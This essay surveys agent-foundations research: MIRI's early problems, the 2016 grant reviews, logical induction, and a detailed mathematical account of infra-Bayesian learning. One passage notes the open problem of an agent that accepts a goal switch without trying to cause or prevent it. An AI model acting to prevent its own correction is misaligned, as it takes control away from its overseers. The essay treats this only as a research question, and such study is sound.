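# Infra-Bayesianism, finite factored sets and selection theorems: what they have proved, and whether they answer the charge that agent foundations was ill-posed

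## What was wrong with the original agent foundations problems, according to their critics?

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized agents, where an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions to achieve a goal. Some researchers work on it as groundwork for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Researchers in the field try to work out what it would mean for an agent to reason and decide well, and leave the problem of building one efficiently until later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, set most of the field's agenda in the 2010s and has since withdrawn from the research.

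From 2016 onwards, outside reviewers and some sympathetic colleagues argued that the agenda was flawed from the start. Some said the problems were so vague that nobody could tell what would count as solving them. Others said that even a good solution would have no bearing on the AI systems people were going to build. These complaints need different answers, though people often treat them as one. Since 2020, researchers have attempted the same kind of work with exact definitions and theorems in three newer agendas: infra-Bayesianism, finite factored sets and selection theorems.

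### Agents, environments and regret

In the usual mathematical model, an agent and an *environment* take turns. The agent outputs an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a *reward*, a number that the agent tries to make large. Some papers instead use a *loss*, which the agent tries to keep small. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action from what it has seen so far.

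Suppose the environment is a machine with two levers. Lever A pays a coin on 80% of pulls and lever B on 50%, but the agent does not know which is better. Someone who knew would always pull A and collect 80 coins per hundred pulls on average, while alternating between the levers collects 65. A policy's *regret* is how much worse it does than the best policy available to someone who knew the true hypothesis, so alternating has a regret of 15 coins per hundred pulls, and it keeps losing at that rate forever. A policy that tries each lever ten times and then correctly settles on A loses 3 coins on average during the trial and nothing afterwards, so its average regret per pull shrinks towards zero. (Ten tries can mislead, so serious algorithms keep testing the other lever, but more and more rarely.) When theorists say that an agent learns, they usually mean that its average regret goes to zero.

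### The problems as MIRI posed them

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, said they had chosen concrete problems that were open to immediate progress. They took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and works backwards. Nobody can run that search in full, but trees and backtracking became the basic concepts of computer chess, and MIRI wanted equivalent concepts for general intelligence.

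One gap concerned learning. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that guesses the next bit in a sequence. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that might be producing the sequence, and it gives simpler programs more weight. Marcus Hutter later added actions and rewards, and named the resulting ideal agent AIXI. Both constructions keep the agent outside the environment, with only a channel between them, whereas a real machine is part of the world it is learning about. Soares and Fallenstein therefore asked which environments contain a given agent, what "simpler" means among those environments, and how to score the agent. They called this the problem of naturalized induction.

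Decision theory had a similar gap. The obvious rule is to work out what would happen under each available action and choose the best. But a deterministic program in a deterministic world takes exactly one action, so what "would" happen under the others needs a definition. Their example is a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the program holds the copy's move fixed while varying its own, it defects, even though the copy must make the same move. One can instead stipulate that the copy's move changes too, but then one has to define what counts as a copy. The definition must settle whether the same algorithm in another programming language counts, and whether a program that matches it 98% of the time does.

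Logical uncertainty arises even when a reasoner knows every relevant fact. Someone may have the complete blueprint of an elaborate machine and still lack the time to work out which chute a ball will come out of. Standard probability theory treats anyone who knows the blueprint as knowing the answer. The problem is what probabilities a reasoner with limited time should give to an unproved conjecture, or to the output of a program it cannot finish running.

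The answer to each of these questions would be a definition. An answer to naturalized induction would be a formal problem, and the agenda gives no test for whether it is the right one. Soares and Fallenstein conceded this for logical uncertainty, writing that it was "not yet clear which properties are desirable" in a prior over logical sentences. Five years later, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) was still described in its own text as an informal survey of obstacles to formalizing good reasoning by agents inside their environment.

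Some of the problems were less vague than others, though. One question in the 2014 agenda was already fairly definite, since researchers could agree that a proposed answer had failed. It asked whether some utility function (a numerical statement of an agent's preferences) would make an agent switch goals on demand without giving it any reason to cause or prevent the switch. Stuart Armstrong proposed a solution, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, later reported that he and Fallenstein had seen that the original version did not work at all.

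### What the 2016 reviewers said

The vagueness complaint appears most clearly in the documents from a grant decision. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and asked four technical advisors and eight academics to review them. One was a draft by Vanessa Kosoy, who later started infra-Bayesianism, and Scott Garrabrant, who later invented finite factored sets, had co-written two of the others. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

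Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) include two external reviews of "Inductive Coherence", a paper on logical uncertainty. The paper describes a program M that, given a mathematical sentence f and a number n, returns a probability. As n grows, M(n, f) approaches a limit, and the limits obey the laws of probability. The paper also imposes other conditions, including one on sequences of sentences in which each implies the next. One reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but could not see why these were the "right" properties, or why anyone should care about such sequences. This reviewer also suspected that no procedure could tell how close M(n, f) was to its limit at a given n, which would leave a decision-maker who had to stop early with no assurance at all. The other reviewer called the significance of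 the result largely subjective, and asked for natural examples on which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not.

The theorem was exact and the proof looked right, but the reviewers had no earlier statement of the problem against which to judge the definition, so they relied on taste.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted that the paper needed examples and supplied one. The standard axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction. Some earlier methods treat these as independent, so they give probability zero to all of them being true together, and a reasoner using such a method cannot even suppose that arithmetic holds. This is a good answer because it names a task on which the older methods fail. Soares was less reassuring about the choice of problems, which he attributed to mathematical intuition.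 He found that intuition very hard to pass on, and hoped that a track record would in time allow a more objective judgement. Until then, an outsider has only the intuition to go on. He had anticipated the reception. Before the reviews, he gave a 60% chance to a verdict of "meh" from external reviewers of this paper, and he expected most of them to say that they did not quite understand the problem.

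In comments written before the reviews and printed with Soares's reply, Yudkowsky argued that progress in AI safety mostly looks like conceptual clarity, and that most of its benefit comes from stating problems crisply enough for people to see that they are unsolved. That seems a reasonable standard, and the reviews suggest that the papers had not met it.

Another of the reviewed papers dealt with forecasting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. It measured regret against the best of a set of forecasters, and it began with an impossibility result. If outcomes come in ever longer batches, every outcome within a batch is the same, and the learner sees none of them until the batch ends, then no learner can guarantee that its average regret will go to zero. The paper also proved that a learner can come to match one of the forecasters if that forecaster already makes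 the best possible predictions given the observations so far.

An external reviewer found gaps in the proof of a central lemma. Soares agreed that the proof had been lax, and Jessica Taylor, a coauthor, posted clarifications. The assumptions drew stronger criticism. The same reviewer thought it close to self-defeating to allow infinitely many forecasters and unlimited computing power when the original question arose because computing power is limited. An internal reviewer, one of the technical advisors, pointed out that the theorem assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. This assumption removes much of the difficulty. The internal reviewer would rather assume that the hypotheses are wrong somewhere and make the system robust to the error.

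### Would solutions matter for real systems?

The technical advisors' main complaint was irrelevance, which they raised even against the paper that impressed people most. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had studied software that replaces itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong, consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency, which makes it hard for a program to trust a successor that reasons as it does. Fallenstein and Kumar built a working implementation, inside an existing theorem prover, in which a system can check systems that check further systems, to any depth, given strong enough axioms about infinite sets. The external reviewer called it an important milestone and guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project at once. Yet one of Open Philanthropy's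 internal reviewers thought the problem would probably never arise in practice, and expected future AI systems to reason by heuristics and use logic only where it helped.

That problem is clearly defined. Conversely, the reviewer who doubted the definitions in "Inductive Coherence" was enthusiastic about the general area, so a research programme can have either fault without the other.

Soares replied that MIRI did not want to build AI systems out of theorem provers. He said it used logic because logic was the best language available for claims such as "this program outputs 7", and he argued that a heuristic that approximates something unworkable will probably not work well either. That argument is somewhat persuasive, but it does not show that practical reasoners will run into Gödel's obstacle, and Soares agreed with a reviewer that principled probabilistic reasoners probably would not.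 He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer who had spent about a hundred hours studying the agenda, made the fullest case that it was irrelevant. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and the standard decision theories were unsatisfying. But he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped predict or fix a fault in an actual AI system. AIXI was the nearest precedent, and it had served at most as inspiration. He gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help in building aligned AI if little other alignment work was done, and about 10% after accounting for alternatives such as training systems to reason in ways that humans approve of. These were personal estimates,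 and Dewey warned that parts of his assessment were probably mistaken. Soares replied that AIXI had mostly combined ideas the field already had, and that probability theory was a better precedent because engineers use it to understand their methods even if they never do an exact Bayesian calculation. That October, Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, despite its earlier reservations.

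### Is there a theory to find?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked why anyone expected a tidy theory of intelligence at all. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, dates Ngo's phrase "realism about rationality" to September 2018. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Physicists can write an equation for momentum and prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a simple formula for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings.

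If that is right, the vagueness of MIRI's questions is permanent. But Ngo wrote the essay mainly to explain a view, and gave little argument for it. By 2020 Ngo preferred to frame the disagreement as one about relevance, namely how much we can learn from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence about the systems that people actually worry about. At least one defender of the programme said that giving up "realism" would hardly change their opinion of the research, and according to the wiki page, the parties also disagree about what their disagreement is.

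The blogger nostalgebraist, in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, gave a more specific argument. Theories such as AIXI define rationality as searching a set of strategies and following the best one. AIXI searches all computable strategies but is not itself computable, so it lies outside the set it searches. An agent that is part of the world cannot search from outside the set, because any search it can carry out is itself one of the strategies in the set. A strong chess player may play much like someone who had consulted every chess player in the world and weighed their advice by past results, but does not choose moves that way, even approximately.

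A commenter replied that mathematicians had already defined AIXI-like agents that live in the same world and reach an equilibrium. nostalgebraist accepted that the result was relevant, but pointed out that it concerns agents as powerful as the theory's ideal, so it cannot explain why a real robot is well or badly designed. In 2019 nostalgebraist compared this kind of alignment research to the work of a monastery, which is admirable but might go on for centuries, with no reason to expect success by any given date.

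### Logical induction, and what to ask of a theorem

At least one result from the older programme does not fit this picture. In 2016 MIRI announced "Logical Induction", a paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, describing it as a method for giving reasonable probabilities to conjectures faster than deduction can settle them. The paper defines success using a market. Each day the reasoner posts prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical sentences, while a theorem prover slowly reveals which sentences it has proved. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner succeeds if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited possible gains from these prices while risking only a limited loss. The paper proves that a computable procedure can set such prices.

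That condition implies that the prices converge and that their limits obey the laws of probability. It also implies that if the distant digits of π look random to every efficient trader, the reasoner learns to give each possible digit a probability of about one tenth. Soares traced the result to the two papers that had not impressed the reviewers. One had a method for respecting logical relations between sentences, and the other had a method for learning statistical patterns. The simple versions of the two methods conflicted, and the attempt to combine them led to the market. That is some evidence for MIRI's intuition about which problems to pursue.

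Logical induction and newer work can be judged by the same three tests. The work should state its problem exactly enough that an outsider could recognise a solution or a refutation, give a proof that others can check, and rest on assumptions that cover the case that motivated it. Logical induction passes the first two tests but passes the third only in part. It was meant to help explain reasoners that are short of computing time, and the procedure, though computable, is far too slow for any of them. Its guarantees also concern the long run, whereas an internal reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" had wanted to know whether a fixed system, thinking for a fixed time, behaves reasonably. Passing all three tests would answer the complaint about vagueness but only part of the complaint about relevance, since the case that motivated a theorem may never arise in a real machine.

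Infra-Bayesianism, part of Kosoy's wider programme for a mathematical theory of learning agents, is an attempt to explain how an agent can learn without realizability, the assumption that the true world is among its hypotheses. Garrabrant's finite factored sets represent a set of possible outcomes as a product of independent coordinates, which is used to infer the order of events from data. Selection theorems describe the structure that agents will have if a process such as training or evolution selects them for success in a broad class of environments.

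## How does infra-Bayesianism let an agent learn about a world it cannot fully model?

Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published the foundations of infra-Bayesianism online in 2020, starting with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Realizability requires one of the learner's hypotheses to describe its environment completely and correctly. An infra-Bayesian agent needs only a hypothesis that correctly describes part of its environment, such as "every second bit of this sequence is 0", which can leave the other bits unspecified.

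### Why the true world is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a probability, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that best predicted its observations. The prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero. If it does, and the learner keeps to one policy, a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that the learner's predictions will come to match what happens. The theorem does not apply to a prior without a grain of truth.

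Sometimes this does little harm. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Brittany Gelb (2025) considers a learner who assumes that a coin has some fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the learner gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best that any fixed bias can do. Suppose instead that the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After the 4 heads, the learner has seen 5 heads in 7 flips and gives heads a probability of 2/3, just as a run of 8 tails begins. By the end of that run it gives tails a probability of 11/17, just before 16 heads, and it keeps making the same mistake however many flips it sees.

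A real agent cannot fully model the world by adding more hypotheses. It has to compute with them, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent itself, but the world contains the agent and perhaps others just as complex. A perfect self-model would also create a paradox, because the agent could look up what the model predicted it would do and do the opposite. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, because all their hypotheses are.

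A commenter on Gelb's essay doubted that learning always requires simulation. Suppose someone labels networks of points with either the size of the largest group in which every point is linked to every other, or the size of the largest group with no links. Both numbers are NP-hard to compute, yet a learner can find out which one is being used by asking for the label of a single fully linked network. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though it is a judgement about plausibility, not a theorem.

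The difficulty is greatest when an agent faces others like itself. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly and each tries to predict the other. Alice can learn to predict Bob by Bayesian reasoning only if her prior gives positive probability to his strategy. If Bob is as complex as she is, she cannot represent everything he might do, so in general his strategy is not in her prior. Bob has the same problem with Alice. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) traces this *grain of truth problem* to the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

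Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proposed a solution in which all the agents consult a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. But such a device could answer consistently in an enormous number of ways. The solution works only if all the agents use the same oracle, and agents that have never met have no obvious way to arrange this.

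### Credal sets

An agent can express "every second bit is 0" and nothing more as the set of all probability distributions over bit sequences that make those bits 0 with certainty. The other bits are random in some of these distributions, the binary digits of π in others, and in others a pattern that no computer could generate. The agent must not average the distributions, because any average is itself a single distribution with definite probabilities for the other bits, and would again commit the agent to a complete description that is probably wrong.

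A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that it includes its limit points, which ensures that it has a worst member rather than an endless series of worse and worse ones. "Convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. For a single coin flip, a credal set is an interval, such as "the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.45". Adding mixtures doesn't change the worst case, because the expected loss under a mixture is an average of the expected losses under the distributions being mixed, and an average is never worse than the worst of them.

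None of this was new in 2020. The philosopher Isaac Levi used the term "credal set", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces the field's usual name at least as far back as Peter Walley's 1991 book on statistical reasoning. Levi argued that someone can decline to give a probability because they have clearly judged that the evidence does not support one, rather than because they are confused.

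In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that no single probability distribution explains. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case has both preferences. In the worst case, red has a 1/3 chance of winning and blue has none, while "not red" has a 2/3 chance and "not blue" has 1/3. In the 1980s Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this worst-case rule from axioms about preference. Kosoy told Filan that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism was to connect imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts repeatedly and learns from the results.

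### Laws, Murphy and regret

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis about an environment is called a *law*. In simple cases, a law assigns a credal set to each action, and the next observation must come from some distribution in that set. In general, it assigns each policy a credal set of distributions over everything that might happen. A law does not specify how the environment selects a distribution from the set. To get a guarantee, theorists imagine an adversary called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and selects the distributions that maximize the agent's loss over its whole life. Murphy plans ahead and may treat the agent well for a while to mislead it.

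*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (David Matolcsi, 2023) gives an example with three possible observations. If the agent takes action X, observation 1 has a probability between 17% and 31%. If it takes action Y, observations 2 and 3 are equally likely, but the law puts no limit on the probability of observation 1. Suppose observation 1 gives a loss of 10 and the others give no loss. If the agent takes X, Murphy can at worst set the probability of observation 1 to 31%, for an expected loss of 3.1. If it takes Y, Murphy can make observation 1 certain, for a loss of 10, so the agent chooses X.

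A Bayesian would also choose X here, but would not always agree with an infra-Bayesian. Suppose X kept the probability of observation 1 between 55% and 60%. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the possibilities would expect to lose 5.75 with X and 5 with Y, and would choose Y. An infra-Bayesian would compare the worst-case expected losses, 6 for X and 10 for Y, and still choose X.

Write π for a policy, Λ for a law, Λ(π) for the credal set that the law assigns to the policy, and L for the agent's loss. The worst-case expected loss is

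Loss(π, Λ) = the maximum expected value of L under any distribution in Λ(π)

and the infra-Bayesian regret is

Regret(π, Λ) = Loss(π, Λ) − the minimum of Loss(π*, Λ) over all policies π*.

In the original example, always choosing Y has a regret of 10 − 3.1 = 6.9 per turn. Choosing between X and Y by a fair coin flip has a worst-case loss of 6.55 and a regret of 3.45. If every credal set contains only one distribution, Murphy has nothing to decide, and the definition reduces to ordinary regret. A class of laws is *learnable* if some policy's average regret goes to zero under every law in the class, and Kosoy has proved that some fairly broad classes are learnable.

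Low regret gives the agent a guarantee even in worlds it could never have described. Suppose the probability of observation 1 under X changes from turn to turn, for reasons far too complicated for the agent to model, but always stays between 17% and 31%. The law is true of this world, so an agent with negligible regret under it loses at most about 3.1 per turn on average. This is only an upper limit on the loss. If Y were harmless, the agent could choose X forever and still have zero regret under this law, because regret compares worst cases.

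Gelb also describes a bet in which a Bayesian reliably loses money. Omega, an imaginary agent that predicts facts and people extremely well, has two yes-or-no questions whose answers are independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no". Omega asks one of them and offers a bet that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, has a single distribution over the answers and over which question Omega will ask. Whatever that distribution is, choosing the likelier answer to each question gives him at least an even chance of winning by his own estimate, so he bets. But Omega asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, and he has only a 1/4 chance of being right on both. Bob therefore loses 47.5 cents per round on average (0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10).

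Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set containing every way Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. However she bets, she would lose under some distribution in the set, so she declines. Bob could also avoid losing by supposing that his bets influence the facts, but that would be a very odd theory of cause and effect.

### Why the agent needs an offset when it updates

The agents described so far choose their whole policy in advance. Learners usually revise their beliefs as they go, and the standard method for credal sets is to apply Bayes's rule to each distribution separately. An agent that does this and then plans for the worst case may abandon its original plan.

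Appel and Kosoy show this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. Since these are rewards and not losses, Murphy minimizes them. The agent does not know which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

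When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. The agent must still decide what to say when the coin lands heads. Before the flip, the expected rewards are as follows.

| Plan if the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

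So the agent plans to say "tails" however the coin lands. (It could do better by randomizing, but Appel and Kosoy consider only deterministic policies.) Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so Bayes's rule rules out neither. Saying "heads" would earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If REVERSE HEADS paid 0.1 for saying "heads" here, the agent would prefer to break the plan, even though the plan was better before the flip, by 0.5 to 0.3.

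The agent went wrong by forgetting the reward it could have received if the coin had landed tails. That possibility contributed 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Appel and Kosoy therefore replace each distribution with an *a-measure*, a pair (m, b). The measure m is the part of the distribution that agrees with the observations, without the usual rescaling to a total of 1. The offset b is the expected reward from the possibilities that the observations have ruled out. To evaluate an action, the agent takes its expected reward under m and adds b.

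After the coin lands heads, COPY becomes a measure of size 1/2 with an offset of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS becomes a measure of size 1/2 with an offset of 0.25. Saying "heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. These values match the table, so the agent says "tails" as planned. The size of m also matters. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 50% and another gave it 1%, the agent's next action makes fifty times as much difference to its overall prospects under the first.

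An *infradistribution* is essentially a closed, convex set of a-measures, normalized so that a guaranteed reward of 0 has a worst-case value of 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 has a worst-case value of 1. The full definition also adds every point that could never be the worst case, so two sets that always lead to the same decisions count as the same infradistribution. A credal set is the special case in which every measure has size 1 and every offset is 0.

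Kosoy prefers an equivalent description. A probability distribution can be treated as a rule for calculating expected values, under which an equal mix of two bets is worth exactly their average. Under an infradistribution, the mix is worth *at least* the average. For example, if the agent knows nothing about a coin, a bet that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case value of 0, and so does a bet that pays 1 on tails, but half of each pays 0.5 for certain.

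### What Appel and Kosoy proved in 2020

Appel and Kosoy's main consistency result is that the update rule is *dynamically consistent*. With the rest of its plan held fixed, the agent ranks its options after an observation exactly as it would have ranked them beforehand. They also proved that updating on one event and then another gives the same result as updating on both at once. An agent with a prior over several infradistributions can update each one separately, then reweight it by the probability it gave to the event, much as in Bayes's theorem. For a single ordinary distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes's rule. They also proved that the two descriptions of an infradistribution correspond one to one, and found a counterpart of the complete class theorem, a classical result connecting policies that no other policy beats in every case with policies that are optimal under some prior.

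The drawback of this consistency is that an infra-Bayesian's beliefs are no longer separate from its goals. Two Bayesians with different goals can share their beliefs, because those beliefs depend only on the prior and the observations. An infra-Bayesian's offsets also depend on its rewards and on what it would have done if events had gone differently. One may also ask why the agent should defer to its earlier self. Defenders of the theory reply that one can ask the same about Bayes's rule, and that an agent able to control its successors would want them to carry out its plans. This is a reasonable answer for agents that build or modify other agents, but less so for anyone who thinks that new circumstances can justify abandoning an earlier plan.

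These theorems are exact, but they mostly concern objects the theory itself introduced. In the comments on *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* (2023), Matolcsi distinguished such "internal" results from "external" ones, which answer questions people were already asking. Matolcsi gave the work on Newcomb's problem as an example of an external result.

### Newcomb's problem

Omega presents two boxes, and the player may take the first box alone or both. The first contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the player would take it alone, and is otherwise empty. The second contains $1,000. Once the boxes are in place, taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the first, yet players who take only the first leave much richer.

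In the usual model, an environment responds to what the agent does, but Omega responds to the agent's policy, meaning what the agent *would* do. Appel and Kosoy make use of the fact that Murphy already knows this policy. Their law leaves Omega's prediction open for Murphy to fill in, and gives the agent an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, if it ever acts against the prediction. Omega is never wrong, so the agent will never see anything that contradicts this law.

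If the agent takes one box, the prediction "both" would send it to Nirvana, so Murphy chooses "one box" and the agent gets $1 million. If the agent takes both boxes, Murphy chooses "both" for the same reason, and the agent gets $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box. Without Nirvana, Murphy would leave the first box empty in either case, and the agent would take both.

The infinite reward may seem to have been added just to produce the right answer, and Matolcsi called it "kind of hacky". Kosoy told Filan that a later version replaces it with an empty credal set. After a wrong prediction, the law then permits no distribution, which is how the theory represents impossibility. By mathematical convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinity, so the agent makes the same choices as before.

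Nobody has to tell the agent that it is playing this game. It can consider this law alongside others, occasionally take one box, and learn from the results. The law involves only a prediction and a test of that prediction, so this approach partly avoids a difficulty that Soares and Fallenstein raised about the prisoner's dilemma, where the reasoner needed a definition of what counts as a copy of itself.

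Whether the method works depends on the test. In a variant with transparent boxes, the agent can see whether the first box is full before choosing. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the first one full, Omega leaves it empty, and the agent never has the chance to prove the prediction wrong. Murphy can then choose the false prediction without sending the agent to Nirvana.

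Gelb's series of posts, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, states a theorem that relates optimal behaviour under the law to optimal behaviour in the original problem, if the problem meets a condition called *pseudocausality*. Roughly, an agent that Omega has mispredicted must have some chance of reaching a situation where it can show this. One problem that meets the condition is *counterfactual mugging*, in which Omega flips a coin and, on heads, asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays $1 million, but only to an agent that would have handed over the $100. Before the flip, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $499,950 on average. The condition holds because a mispredicted agent has a 50% chance of being asked for the money, and its response would then prove Omega wrong.

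### Is worst-case reasoning paralysing?

An obvious objection is that the worst case is nearly always terrible. A person might have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, and nobody makes good decisions by assuming this will happen.

An infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over many laws and assumes the worst only within each law. If ζ(Λ) is the prior probability of law Λ, the agent chooses the policy π that minimizes the sum of ζ(Λ) × Loss(π, Λ) over all the laws. Suppose it gives 95% to the law about actions X and Y, and 5% to a law under which a disaster causes a loss of 10 whatever it does. Then the total is 0.95 × 3.1 + 0.05 × 10 = 3.445 for X and 10 for Y. The disaster adds 0.5 to both, so it doesn't affect the choice. Other laws can cap the chance of a stroke at a low level, and the agent can learn to rely on them.

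The agent also needs this prior to learn. Suppose it had only one credal set, containing every possible prior over a coin's bias. After any number of heads, some of those priors would still make another head very unlikely, so the agent's uncertainty would never shrink. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead give some probability to a law under which the chance of heads is always between 60% and 70%, bet accordingly, and stop if it loses more than the law allows.

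Within each law, the agent reasons from the worst case because this gives a limit on losses that holds in any environment that obeys the law. Best-case reasoning would not guarantee it anything, and taking an average would require the probabilities that the law leaves out.

How well the reply works depends on the prior. Even if a meteor is coming, some actions are better than others, such as phoning one's parents. An agent that gives the meteor a probability of 5% will phone them if doing so takes little effort. But if the agent's only law allows the meteor any probability, it will plan its whole day around the meteor. Kosoy proposes giving more weight to simple laws, much as Solomonoff gave more weight to simple programs. The standard guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor requires the whole sequence to come from a computable process. The infra-Bayesian guarantee requires only that the world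 have some simple regularities the agent can exploit, which is a much weaker assumption and a more plausible one for an agent smaller than its world.

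## Does an infra-Bayesian learner behave sensibly outside its hypotheses?

Low regret under a true law limits how much an agent loses, but the agent can stay within that limit and still act foolishly. David Matolcsi's 2023 essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* works out what the limit rules out. Matolcsi had spent several months studying the theory with Kosoy as mentor. The theorems come from Kosoy or from standard learning theory, but the examples that test the infra-Bayesian theorems are Matolcsi's own.

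### What the theorems guarantee

Matolcsi's agent may live forever but cares less about later losses. If ℓₜ is the loss on turn t and γ is a number slightly below 1, the agent's overall loss is

L = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …)

This is a weighted average, so an agent that loses 1 on every turn has L = 1. An agent with γ = 0.99 in effect plans over about 100 turns, and one with γ = 0.999 over about 1,000. A class of laws is learnable for such agents if a policy can be chosen for each γ so that the regret under every law in the class goes to zero as γ goes to 1. An agent with γ very close to 1 can experiment for its first hundred turns and barely raise L.

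The simplest laws describe a *robust bandit* (Matolcsi calls it an infra-bandit), a repeated choice in which each action has its own credal set, which is the same on every turn. The earlier law about actions X and Y is an example. Every class of robust bandits with finitely many actions is learnable, because an agent can learn it by nearly always taking the action with the lowest average loss so far and occasionally trying the others, less and less often but without ever stopping.

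Let c be the worst-case expected loss of the safest action. Under the law, Murphy can't push that action's average loss much above c in the long run, so the agent will abandon any other action whose average rises above c. Murphy can mislead the agent only by giving it low losses first. In the earlier example, X is the safest action and c is 3.1. Suppose Murphy makes Y harmless for 100 turns and then inflicts a loss of 10 every time. After 45 bad turns, the average loss on Y passes 3.1 and the agent goes back to X. Over those 145 turns it has lost 450, or about 3.1 per turn, which is about the same as X's worst case. The experiments become too rare to affect the average, so the regret goes to zero.

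Kosoy also proved a broader theorem about laws with hidden states. The world is in one of finitely many states, the agent sees an observation that depends on the state, and the law gives a credal set for the next state after each action. A class of such laws is learnable if every law in it is *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does, and so can recover from any mistake.

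### A learner that fails on 010101

Both theorems concern worlds that obey one of the agent's laws. Matolcsi shows that an ordinary learner can do well across a broad class of worlds without doing reasonably well outside it.

Suppose the observations are 0s and 1s, action X incurs no loss, and action Y incurs a loss of 1. The agent should always take X. Its hypotheses are ordinary bandits, in which each action gives a 1 with some fixed probability. One possible policy takes Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches to X forever once the pattern breaks. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, this policy takes Y for two turns on average, and no other probability raises the average above 2.2. Its regret therefore goes to zero under every hypothesis, so it counts as a successful learner. But if the observations always alternate, it loses 1 on every turn forever.

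Adding a little noise to the world does not remove the problem, because a policy could fail in the same way on every sequence that roughly alternates. Matolcsi thought the example was contrived, since it is hard to see why anyone would end up with such a policy, and wondered whether selection theorems might explain why training would not produce one. But the example still shows that low regret within a class does not guarantee good behaviour outside it.

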